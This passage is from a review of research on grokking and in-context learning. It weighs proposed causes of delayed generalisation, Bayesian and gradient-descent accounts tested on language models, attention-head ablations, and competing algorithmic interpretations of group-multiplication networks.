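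Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, appear at first to have replicated this at 16, 32 and 64 bits. They were testing whether grokking changes how much accuracy a network gains per unit of energy. In runs of up to 500 epochs, they started the intervention at epoch 50, strengthened it at epochs 100 and 150, and saw no grokking. In runs of 20,000 epochs, they started it at a random point after epoch 5,000. Accuracy then jumped, on average, 42, 44 and 39 epochs later at the three precisions on addition modulo 113, and 59, 77 and 59 epochs later on handwritten digits.

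The starting points were random, so the jumps are probably not coincidences, but their cause is unclear. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher describe the method as adding large constants to the loss, which would change the gradient only through rounding errors. They also write that softmax collapse triggers grokking, whereas Prieto and colleagues found that it prevents grokking. A footnote mentions a projection, so Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher's code may do what Prieto and colleagues intended. If it does, it is odd that they failed to induce grokking early on, since the original method worked from the start of training.

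The addition data may also have let test questions appear in training. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher used 100,000 pairs of numbers, split 60 to 40 between training and test. If the numbers run from 0 to 112, only 12,769 distinct pairs exist, and about 99% of the test questions would also have been in the training set. Until someone repeats the experiment with the formula above and no pairs shared between training and test, it neither supports nor weakens the softmax account.

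### Grokking without a neural network

Linear models can grok, which rules out any claim that grokking always requires new features or circuits. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) also argues that the sudden jump in accuracy can come from how researchers measure it.

In their setting, the error on a new input follows a bell curve around zero. Suppose an answer counts as correct if its error is smaller than c. As the typical error falls from 1,000c to 10c, accuracy rises only from 0.08% to 8%, but as it falls further to c/3, accuracy rises to 99.7%. If the error shrinks at a constant rate, this one smooth decline produces both the plateau and the jump in accuracy. This explains the shape of the accuracy curve, but not grokking in which the test loss rises for a long time before it falls, as in the first report by Power and colleagues.

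Miller and colleagues needed a special setup to make linear regression grok. They used two training points and gave the model four inputs, a number x and three distracting functions of it, such as sin(100x). They set the starting weight on x to 0.0005 and the others to 0.9. The model soon fit the training points but did badly on new ones until about epoch 1,000, and by epoch 2,000 it did roughly as well on both. Their Gaussian processes grokked from ordinary starting values, including on a three-bit parity task with 37 irrelevant inputs.

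When Miller and colleagues removed the penalty on complexity, neither kind of model grokked. They suggest that such a penalty may be necessary in some of their settings, which remains possible. It isn't necessary for grokking in general, because the linear classifier that Beck and colleagues studied has long delays without any regularisation.

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar et al., 2024) reported grokking on modular arithmetic without a neural network. Its method uses the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which input directions most affect a model's predictions. The result counts against explanations that depend on neurons or attention heads. It isn't evidence against the broader idea that features have to change, because the method uses the matrix to find better features.

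### The grokking curve without the expected circuit

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether networks that show the grokking curve also contain the mechanism that usually comes with it. Their transformers, which reuse the same weights in every layer, learned 40,000 invented facts that each link two entities, and then had to combine two facts, as in working out when Barack's wife was born. The expected mechanism identifies the intermediate entity (here, Michelle) in a middle layer and then looks up the second fact. For 5% of the facts, training included the fact alone but no question that combined it with another.

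In an ordinary run, the network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. It began to identify the right intermediate entity on the held-out questions over the next 200,000 steps, and its answers stabilised after about a million. When He and colleagues added training questions that used the held-out facts in both positions, the same mechanism formed within 300,000 steps, so it can form without the long delay.

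When He and colleagues added questions that used those facts only in the second position, the network still showed a grokking curve. But its correct answers no longer came through the intermediate entity, and when they later taught it new facts, it could not combine them with old ones. They call such networks "fake grokked". They looked for the intermediate entity by decoding the middle layers into words, which could miss an entity stored in another form, though the poor transfer suggests a real difference. They tested only this kind of transformer and a few ways of adding data.

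Similarly, Bertolotti and Cazzola report that Pearce and colleagues observed networks with well-organised embeddings that did not generalise, so good representations are not sufficient for generalisation.

### Which claims survive

In the table, a cause is "contributory" if varying it changed the delay or the chance of generalising in at least one experiment. A cause is "untested" if no experiment described so far varied it separately from the others.

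| Proposed cause | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Contributory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | No, in sparse parity | Untested | Untested |
| Weight decay | No | No: it fails on sparse problems and when too strong | Yes: 20% of runs grokked without it, 90% with a moderate amount |
| Falling weight norm | No: networks grokked while it rose | Untested | Untested, because other causes changed with it |
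| Move from lazy to rich training | No: linear models grok | Yes, with a moderate amount of data | Yes: output scale and choice of labels |
| Formation of the expected circuit | No | No: it can form without a long delay | Untested |
| Orderly representations | No: linear models grok | No | Yes, for test loss in a toy model |
| Slingshots | No: plain gradient descent is enough | Untested | Untested |
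| Growing logits | No: networks grok with squared error | Untested | Yes: removing the growth removed the delay |
| Low-complexity pressure | No, except in some settings | Untested | Yes: a direct penalty on complexity shortened the delay |
| Unequal convergence rates | Yes, by definition | Yes, in linear models | Untested in most deep networks |

The softmax-collapse account has no row because it explains why some networks never generalise, while the others explain why generalisation is delayed. Rounding errors are sufficient to cause that failure but not necessary, since too little data can also cause it.

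Nearly every claim that some cause is necessary for grokking has been refuted. The only one that holds in every case, that test error converges more slowly than training error, is true by definition. Claims that a cause can produce or lengthen the delay have mostly survived, partly because they are much harder to refute. One case of grokking without the proposed cause shows that it isn't necessary, but refuting the claim that it can contribute requires showing that it has no effect in any setting. This is why so many explanations remain in circulation despite the many counterexamples found within a few years. Experiments rarely measure how much of the delay each surviving cause accounts for in the same network.

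### One phenomenon or several

A defender of a refuted explanation can reply that the counterexample was not really grokking. Linear regression with two training points and a deliberately bad initialization has little in common with a transformer learning addition, and networks that learn handwritten digits don't grok at ordinary settings. Miller and colleagues lengthened the delay before generalization by adding random bits to the inputs, and it grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits.

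Experimenters induced these cases, but that is a weak objection to them, because grokking in modular addition, the standard example, also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Researchers usually represent each number modulo 113 with 113 inputs, one on and the rest off. When Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random 14-bit string, training and test accuracy rose together, without regularisation. The short strings made the data harder to memorise, but because they were random, they gave no clue to the order of the numbers.

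A more useful test is whether the same intervention changes the delay before generalisation in each case. Adjusting the output scale changed the delay for modular addition, polynomial regression, handwritten digits and a network trained to copy another network, whether or not the experimenters had enlarged the starting weights. StableMax produced grokking without regularisation on three tasks. These results suggest that many of the neural-network cases belong together, and they make it hard to dismiss the cases induced by enlarging the starting weights.

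Several processes can produce grokking, so a shared curve does not guarantee a shared mechanism. He et al. got two mechanisms from one task and one type of network by changing the training data. In linear models, the delay in generalization arises without any change in the features. These linear counterexamples refute claims about every grokking curve, but they do little against claims restricted to neural networks. However, a network that grokked modular addition while its weight norm rose does refute the claim that grokking in neural networks depends on falling weight norms.

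Some explanations may also seem to conflict because they address different parts of the curve. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate whether a network generalises from when it does. They trained networks on addition modulo 97 after shuffling the names of the inputs and answers, and all 30 runs generalised after memorising. They also ran 24 controls on tables that contained every answer once in each row and column but did not come from addition. Those networks fitted the training data but scored below 0.14% on the rest of the table. The structure of the table thus decided whether a network generalised. Among the shuffled tables, about 93% of the variation in when networks generalised came from the random seed for training.

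A theory of which solution weight decay favours can therefore be right about the end of training and still fail to predict the delay, which is the main concern of the lazy-to-rich account. Changing the output scale in both the ordinary and the "fake grokked" networks of He and colleagues would compare the two kinds of claim. If the delay responded the same way in both, laziness would control the timing whichever mechanism the network ended up with. If it responded in only one, the two delays would have different causes, and results from one network could not count against an explanation of the other.

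## Testing the explanations of in-context learning on real language models

Fu and colleagues and Raventós and colleagues trained their transformers only on regression prompts, whereas a language model such as LLaMA learns to use the examples in a prompt without being trained specifically to do so. An explanation that is right about their transformers may therefore be wrong about language models. Researchers have tested three kinds of explanation on language models: that the model performs gradient descent on the examples, that it makes Bayesian predictions from them, and that particular attention heads are responsible for most of its ability to use them.

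### Whether pretraining produces gradient descent

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) separates two claims. The possibility claim is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The pretraining claim is that all weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so, for any well-defined task. Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues supported the possibility claim by constructing suitable weights and by training networks on the same kind of regression problem they later used for testing. Dai and colleagues made something close to the pretraining claim for GPT models.

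As worded, the pretraining claim covers every model and every task, so one counterexample refutes it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strong, and that a more reasonable version would cover only certain tasks or numbers of examples. They kept the general wording because nobody had worked out what those limits should be.

Some of their arguments concern the weights. At LLaMA's size, the query and key matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be more than 99.99% zeros, but LLaMA's own matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its signals. Rotating those coordinates can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one without changing what the network computes.

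They also point out that the construction contains the factor η/N, where η is the learning rate and N the number of examples, and that nobody has explained how fixed weights could adjust to prompts of different lengths. A defender could reply that a standard attention head averages over any number of inputs, because its softmax weights always sum to one.

### A proof from the order of the examples

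Shen and colleagues' best argument needs no assumption about the weights. Let M(S, x) be the model's output for a new input x when the examples S precede it in the prompt. Let M_A(S)(x) be its output for x alone after a learning algorithm A has used S to update the model. If in-context learning is equivalent to A, then for every S and x

M(S, x) = M_A(S)(x).

Now take two orders of the same examples, σ and τ, and subtract:

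M(σ, x) − M(τ, x) = M_A(σ)(x) − M_A(τ)(x).

Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before it changes any weights, so their order doesn't matter. The right-hand side is therefore zero, and if the equation holds, the left-hand side must be zero too. But changing the order of the examples does change a language model's output. Shen and colleagues confirmed this by giving LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a set of news stories labelled by topic, in ten different orders. So in-context learning in LLaMA-7B is not exactly equivalent to this kind of gradient descent. The proof also covers gradient descent on a small model inside the large one, because it holds whichever weights A changes.

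However, the proof doesn't cover algorithms whose results depend on the order of the examples. Stochastic gradient descent is one, because it updates after each example instead of averaging over all of them. Suppose it fits a single weight, starting from 0, to two examples with input 1 and labels 1 and 3. At a learning rate of 0.5, the weight ends at 1.75 if the label 3 comes last and at 1.25 if the label 1 comes last. One step of ordinary gradient descent gives 1 in either order. The construction by Akyürek and colleagues also processes examples one at a time, so the proof doesn't cover it.

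Shen and colleagues therefore measured the order sensitivity of stochastic gradient descent and Adam on the same examples, and found that in-context learning was still much more sensitive. This comparison is weaker than the proof because the order effect depends on settings such as the learning rate. In the example above, the gap between the two results is 2η², so halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter. A defender could also suppose that attention gives later examples more weight in the gradient, which would make order matter enough to match the measurements. That version would be worth defending only if it predicted which orders change the answer and in which direction.

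Order sensitivity also can't distinguish between gradient descent and Bayesian inference as explanations. If a Bayesian learner treats the examples as exchangeable, their order doesn't affect its prediction, so order sensitivity counts against the exact form of both accounts.

### Fine-tuning LLaMA on the examples in the prompt

Shen and colleagues also compared the two procedures directly. They gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples in a prompt and recorded its output. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of the model on the same examples and tested it without the examples in its prompt. They used four text-classification datasets, including AGNews, and fine-tuned at four learning rates for 200 passes through the examples. To imitate gradient descent on a hidden model, they also fine-tuned only the value matrix of one attention layer, in the middle of the network or near the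 top.

They compared accuracy and each model's ten most probable tokens. Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly on every measure. For comparison, they also prompted the model with the same examples in a different order. The results from the two orderings were far closer to each other than either was to a fine-tuned model's.

The accuracy gap was also large. The model got 42% of AGNews questions right after fine-tuning on eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. On the other three sets, accuracy was 36% to 49% with eight examples and 65% to 75% with 512. Shen and colleagues describe the 512-example results on these three sets as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

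These results show that prompting LLaMA is not like fine-tuning it for 200 passes. They are less informative about the gradient-descent account, which proposes about one step per layer, or about 32 steps for LLaMA-7B. Shen and colleagues note that 200 passes over eight examples is likely to cause overfitting. When they compared models fine-tuned at different learning rates and for different numbers of passes, most pairs had little overlap in their top ten tokens. If two runs of gradient descent can differ this much, a difference between a prompted and a fine-tuned model is not good evidence that prompting isn't gradient descent. Shen and colleagues also say that they could not search every part of the network for a hidden model, because it would take too much computation.

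### Similarity scores in untrained models

Dai and colleagues supported the pretraining claim by reporting that prompting and fine-tuning change a GPT model's internal signals in similar ways. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, using the same 1.3-billion-parameter language model and six text-classification datasets. They found problems with both the scores and the controls.

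One score is the cosine similarity between two changes in a layer's attention output: the change when examples are added to the prompt, and the change when the model is fine-tuned on them. Dai and colleagues scaled each output to length 1 before subtracting, which inflates the score. Let z be the output without examples, and let r and r′ be two unrelated random vectors whose squared length is three times that of z. After scaling, the changes from z to z + r and from z to z + r′ are

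(r − z) / 2‖z‖ and (r′ − z) / 2‖z‖.

Both contain −z, so their cosine similarity is 1/4, although r and r′ are unrelated. With this scaling, the real model's average score over the six sets was 0.19, lower than this noise's score. Without the scaling, the average fell to 0.10.

Deutch and colleagues then computed the scores for a network with random weights. Such a network can't learn from a prompt, so any similarity it shows must come from the architecture or the score. On five of the sets, the attention-output score averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained network, so on those sets it can't be evidence about how in-context learning works.

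They say the untrained networks do at least as well as trained ones. That is true of this score but less so of another, which compares changes in the attention weights. On that second score, the trained network got 0.31 on one set of film reviews and the untrained one got 0.05. The trained network was moderately ahead on two other sets and about level with the untrained one on the remaining two. Some similarity between prompting and fine-tuning in trained models may therefore be real.

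They also found a structural reason to doubt the match. When a prompt contains examples, each layer's output depends only on the layers below it, but in fine-tuning, each layer's update depends on a gradient that comes back from the layers above. They designed a variant of gradient descent that avoids this mismatch by turning each layer's output into a prediction of the next token and updating the layer from that prediction's error. This raised the average attention-output score from 0.10 to 0.17 and the attention-weight score from 0.27 to 0.34. A cosine similarity of 0.17 still corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, close to the 90 degrees of unrelated vectors.

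Deutch and colleagues note that none of this refutes the results on regression. In those results, "gradient descent" means updating a small linear model that the network represents internally, whereas Dai and colleagues meant updating the language model itself.

### What exchangeable data require of a Bayesian predictor

The Bayesian account has a test of its own. If Z₁ to Z_n are the observations in the prompt and the data are exchangeable, swapping the next two observations doesn't change the joint probability:

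P(Z₁…Z_n, Z_{n+1} = a, Z_{n+2} = b) = P(Z₁…Z_n, Z_{n+1} = b, Z_{n+2} = a).

Summing both sides over a, and dividing by the probability of the prompt, gives

P(Z_{n+2} = b | Z₁…Z_n) = P(Z_{n+1} = b | Z₁…Z_n).

The left-hand side can also be computed by filling in the missing observation Z_{n+1} with each possible value a, so

Σ_a P(Z_{n+1} = a | Z₁…Z_n) · P(Z_{n+2} = b | Z₁…Z_n, a) = P(Z_{n+1} = b | Z₁…Z_n).

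This means that if you let a model generate an observation, add it to the prompt and predict again, the average prediction over many such runs should equal the prediction without the generated observation. This is reasonable because the model learns nothing new by sampling from itself. It is called the martingale property, because a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

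Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior has seen three heads in four coin tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. If that toss comes up heads, the probability of heads on the following toss rises to 5/7, and if it comes up tails, it falls to 4/7. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, which equals the current prediction, as the property requires. A model that also started at 2/3 but moved to 0.8 after heads and 0.5 after tails would average 0.70 and violate the property.

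*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a hypothetical clinical trial to show why the property matters in practice. A company has results for 50 of the 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model violates the property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it fills in that patient first or last, although the order of patients in a trial is irrelevant.

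### Coin flips, bell curves and patients

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They had each model continue a sequence of observations many times and computed three quantities from the continuations:

- The average value at each position, which should not drift as the continuation gets longer.
- The relation between one sample and later ones. A sampled head should raise the chance of heads equally for the next toss and for a toss ten places later.
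- The spread between continuations in the estimated parameter, such as the share of heads. This represents what the model still doesn't know, and it should shrink at a known rate as the prompt gets longer.

They compared the first two with the range that a Bayesian model produces under the same procedure. They also kept the continuations short and removed outliers, because even rare errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each sample, the chance of at least one error is 22% within 25 samples and 63% within 100.

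| Data | Observations in the prompt | Samples generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, 30%, 50% or 70% heads | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except GPT-4 |
| Coin flips, as above | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a bell curve with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear departures in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients described in words, each with or without a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | Departures in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

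For coin flips, the spread between continuations shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. The larger GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to that rate and also followed the martingale property best. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin flips than the larger GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the additional training these two models received to follow instructions. If so, the results for the base models are better evidence about what pretraining produces.

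Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. Choosing another prior would not easily make the hypothesis fit their results, because nearly all reasonable priors lead to the same posterior given enough observations. Replacing the uniform prior with one strongly favouring tails changed the expected range by only about 0.0001.

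However, the results count only against a Bayesian learner that treats the observations as exchangeable. A learner that gives some probability to patterns in the sequence, such as alternation or a repeating code, would not satisfy the martingale property even if it followed Bayes' rule exactly. Xie and colleagues' theory describes such a learner, because their documents have a typical order that the ideal predictor can use. The mostly good results on short runs of coin flips also fit the claim that some models are approximately Bayesian on some simple tasks.

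### Bayesian in expectation

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian on exchangeable data, but propose measuring how much worse a model predicts than a Bayesian does. They use the excess log loss, in bits, which is zero if the two always assign the same probabilities. A model that gave a fair coin a 58% chance of heads would have an excess of about 0.02 bits.

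They prove that the excess for a single order of the examples, averaged over orders, equals the excess of the model's prediction averaged over all orders plus a penalty for using one order instead of the average. Suppose the Bayesian probability of an event is 0.6 and a model assigns 0.5 under one order and 0.7 under the other. Its average prediction is exactly right, but using a single order adds about 0.03 bits of excess on average.

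They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on sequences of random symbols. After 256 symbols, the smaller model's excess was 0.020 bits with two possible symbols and 0.039 with four, and the larger model's was 0.011 and 0.022. When they averaged the smaller model's two-symbol predictions over orders, its gap to the Bayesian prediction was only 0.0022 bits. This figure and the 0.020 measure the gap in opposite directions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that order sensitivity accounts for most of the shortfall. That supports the title's claim that the model is close to Bayesian on average over orders, but someone who uses a single prompt gets the prediction for only one order.

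To see whether a non-Bayesian rule fits as well, Chlon and colleagues compared the smaller model with a rule that predicts each symbol from its observed frequency. With four possible symbols and four observations, the model's prediction, averaged over orders of the observations, was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the frequency rule's. But the frequency rule is a weak rival because it gives zero probability to symbols that haven't appeared yet. When they added 1 to every count to correct this, the rule fitted the model about as well as their Bayesian reference did. This is expected because the corrected rule is itself Bayesian inference with a uniform prior. The comparison shows that the model gives some probability to unseen symbols, which many predictors would do.

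The gaps were bigger on regression. With one input and four examples, the smaller model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones (0.77 bits away) than to those of a least-squares fit that ignores uncertainty about the fitted line (1.43 bits away), but they still didn't match the Bayesian ones closely. With 100 examples, the gap from the Bayesian predictions fell to 0.13 bits.

An experiment could refute this restatement, since the excess loss could have been large. Refuting it would be easier if it specified how many bits of excess loss a model can have and still count as close to Bayesian. A more serious problem is that the Bayesian prediction is the best possible one when the data come from the prior, so any model that predicts well must be close to it, whatever the model does internally. A small excess loss therefore shows only that the model is good at the task.

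They also restarted the position numbers inside each example, so that the model had no information about which example came first. On a Bayesian prediction task, this reduced the variation between orders about 21-fold and raised the loss by only 0.02. In a control task where the first example mattered, the same change raised the loss by 0.54. In small transformers that they trained from scratch, order effects disappeared entirely without position information, but this was bound to happen because these networks averaged over positions before making their prediction. It is therefore fairly clear that the order sensitivity comes from position information, whether or not the rest of the computation is Bayesian.

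### A provable version, and training for coherence

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, start from an identity. If M is a model's prediction, M_B the Bayesian one and f the true value, then

average of (f − M)² = average of (M − M_B)² + average posterior variance of f.

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after a perfect Bayesian has read the prompt. The middle term, called the Bayes gap, is the only part that training can reduce. The identity holds for every predictor, including one that ignores the prompt, so it can't be evidence that models are Bayesian.

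Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, the Bayes gap shrinks as the number of training prompts N and the length p of each prompt grow, mainly through the product pN. They also prove that when training mixes several families of tasks, the uncertainty about which family a prompt comes from falls exponentially with the number of examples. Both results are new, testable predictions. When they trained a GPT-2-type network on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression problems, a formula using pN and N explained 91% of the variation in the Bayes gap, while formulas using only N or only p explained at most 3%. After only a few examples, the network's error also approached that of a Bayesian who knows the family.

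These predictions are about networks trained on the same tasks used to test them, the setting that Shen and colleagues criticised in the work on gradient descent. The simplified transformer also ignores the order of the examples by design, so it can't have the fault that Falck and colleagues found. Wakayama and Suzuki acknowledge these limits and point out that if the examples depend on each other, the Bayesian prediction itself may depend on their order. The word "provably" in their paper's title therefore applies to a well-defined class of networks that doesn't include language models trained on text.

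Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, also tested the martingale property in language models, but used multiple-choice questions. They asked a model to answer the same question repeatedly, adding each answer to the prompt. Because each question had only a few possible answers, they could read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independent answers from the same model into the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift.

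Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which the early answers fail to show, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama-3.1-8B got 78% right when asked once and 50% when its answer came from a long run of repeated answers. When the run started with five independent answers, accuracy returned to 78%. Without those five answers, the settled probabilities were coherent but much less accurate than the model's first answer.

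Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. This greatly reduced the drift, including on question sets they had not used for training. It had an uneven effect on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian prediction but does not guarantee good probabilities. For example, a model that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 has this property but learns nothing from the tosses it sees.

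This work changes the question from whether language models are Bayesian to whether training can make them coherent. It finds that training can, at least for these questions. That result is new, but it doesn't support the original hypothesis, because a model that needs this extra training did not become coherent through pretraining. The repeated answers also aren't examples of a new task, so the test concerns in-context learning only indirectly.

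Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, go beyond checking predictions to test the Bayesian account. They have a network generate long continuations from an empty prompt and calculate, for example, the share of heads in each. If the network is Bayesian, these shares are samples from its prior, and shares from continuations of a non-empty prompt are samples from its posterior. For a small transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior, both sets of samples closely matched the correct distributions, including the posterior after 5 heads and 27 tails.

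This can distinguish between beliefs that lead to the same average prediction. In one of their examples, two priors over the weights of a regression both give the average weights (0.5, 0.5) after a single observation. For the new input (1, −1), both predict 0 on average, but under one prior the most likely outcomes are near 0 and under the other they lie on either side of it. The method assumes that the network treats its data as exchangeable (or, in one version, as a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before), so a language model would first have to pass the martingale test that Falck and colleagues used.

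### Removing induction heads and function-vector heads

Claims about components need a different kind of experiment, usually ablating the relevant heads and comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of other heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a careful version in which the experimenter sets the vectors that the selected heads add to the network's signals to zero, leaves all attention patterns unchanged, and then does the same to an equal number of random heads in each layer. Without the random heads, one can't tell whether the selected heads matter or whether removing any heads would do similar damage.

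In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors, which Todd and colleagues had used to make a model perform a task without examples. The two groups overlapped little. Most induction heads were in the early and middle layers, and the function-vector heads were slightly deeper. From their ablations, Yin and Steinhardt concluded that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. This contradicts the simple version of the older account, which attributes in-context learning mainly to induction heads.

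Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) found in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* that removing induction heads greatly impaired in-context learning in Qwen2.5 models. They gave the models sequences of random tokens built from repeated chunks. The same tokens appeared in different orders in different chunks, so the model had to work out which chunk it was in to predict the next token. With all induction heads removed, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

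These results are compatible if "in-context learning" covers several abilities. Induction heads predict a repeated sequence of random tokens by copying from earlier in the prompt. Copying is not enough to give the antonym of a new word, because the antonym may not appear in the prompt. A researcher who tests only one kind of task will therefore find that one kind of head matters most. To test this explanation, researchers could remove each group of heads from the same model and measure its performance on both kinds of task, removing random heads as a control each time.

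Yin and Steinhardt report that function-vector heads also have relatively high induction scores, and induction heads relatively high function-vector scores. Removing one group may therefore remove some of the other ability as well, so a fair comparison would use heads that score high on one measure and low on the other. Saanum and colleagues also show that some induction heads, in later layers, learned during the prompt to attend only to continuations from the right kind of chunk, while others attended to all continuations equally. When the researchers removed a single head in the layer before one of the more selective heads, the selective head still found earlier continuations but almost completely lost its ability to pick those from the right kind of chunk. A score that counts both types as induction heads mixes simple copying with something closer to recognising a context.

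The other complication is that heads can replace each other. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues warned that the effect of removing several heads is not the sum of the effects of removing each one. A later part of the network might use two heads but work reasonably well with either, so removing either one alone would suggest that it doesn't matter. They also found that removing most of the other heads increased their score for in-context learning. Their explanation is that the model could predict some words either from general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. With the general knowledge damaged, more of the prediction depended on the earlier text, so the score rose although the model was no better at using that text. In an ablation study that reports only such a score, damage to a model's general knowledge can therefore look like improved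 in-context learning.

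## When two explanations describe the same trained network

Researchers who disagree about attention heads in language models can analyse only part of what those models do. Researchers have also disagreed about much smaller networks in which they could examine every weight. These disputes are about which algorithm a trained network runs (Marr's algorithmic level), not why training produced it.

### Combining permutations

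A permutation rearranges a fixed number of items. Take four cards in the order 1 2 3 4. Swapping the first and third gives 3 2 1 4, and reversing the row then gives 4 1 2 3. Reversing first and swapping second gives 2 3 4 1, so the order of the two operations matters. A set of operations is a group if doing one after another always gives an operation in the set and every operation can be undone by one in the set. Addition modulo 113 is also a group, but order doesn't matter in it.

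The most studied case is the group of 120 permutations of five items, which has 14,400 ordered pairs. A network receives two permutations as arbitrary symbols and has to name their combination, a task on which it also groks. Each of its 128 hidden units adds a number that depends on the first input to one that depends on the second, then applies a ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

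### Matrices or cosets

In a matrix representation, each group element a has a matrix ρ(a), and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combination, so ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer and scores each candidate answer c by

trace(ρ(ab) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. If the matrices are rotations, this is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found for modular addition.

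In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. One consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and the other records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. They also recovered the 4 × 4 matrix ρ(ab) almost exactly from the hidden layer. Removing this matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.79 expected from uniform guessing.

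Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found a different algorithm. Suppose that the permutation applied first moves the item in place 5 to place j, and the one applied second moves the item in place k to place 1. The combination moves the item in place 5 to place 1 exactly when j = k. A hidden unit can check this by adding two numbers:

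| Place (j or k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero only if j = k. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so a second unit with the signs reversed detects those. When either unit is active, the network can rule out every answer that moves the item in place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and together they identify the permutation. The 24 permutations that move the item in place 5 to a given place form a coset, and the unit responds to all of them in the same way.

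Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five items and 100 on six. More than 99% of the hidden units varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and in most units this variation was almost zero. When they removed the units without this property from the five-item networks, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128. They found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial even-or-odd case.

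Much of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account. For the 4 × 4 representation, the trace equals the number of items that ab and c put in the same place, minus one, so a network that only counts these items will give the same scores. Recovering ρ(ab) from the hidden layer doesn't distinguish the accounts either. The scores for all 120 answers determine ρ(ab), and the network computes those scores linearly from the hidden layer, so a linear readout could recover ρ(ab) under either account.

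### Interventions that fit the wrong algorithm

Stander and colleagues also changed their networks to test whether the hidden units check cosets. If they do, reversing the sign of both inputs to the units should do no harm, for example, while reversing only one should ruin the answers. The results agreed with their account.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the integers modulo 53 have no subgroups except the whole group and {0}, so a network can't be using cosets to add.

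| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations of five items | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

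Every change affected both kinds of network in the same direction. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss in both, a result that Stander and colleagues had said the matrix account did not predict. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results are weak evidence for it, because networks that cannot use cosets respond in the same direction.

### One structure behind both accounts

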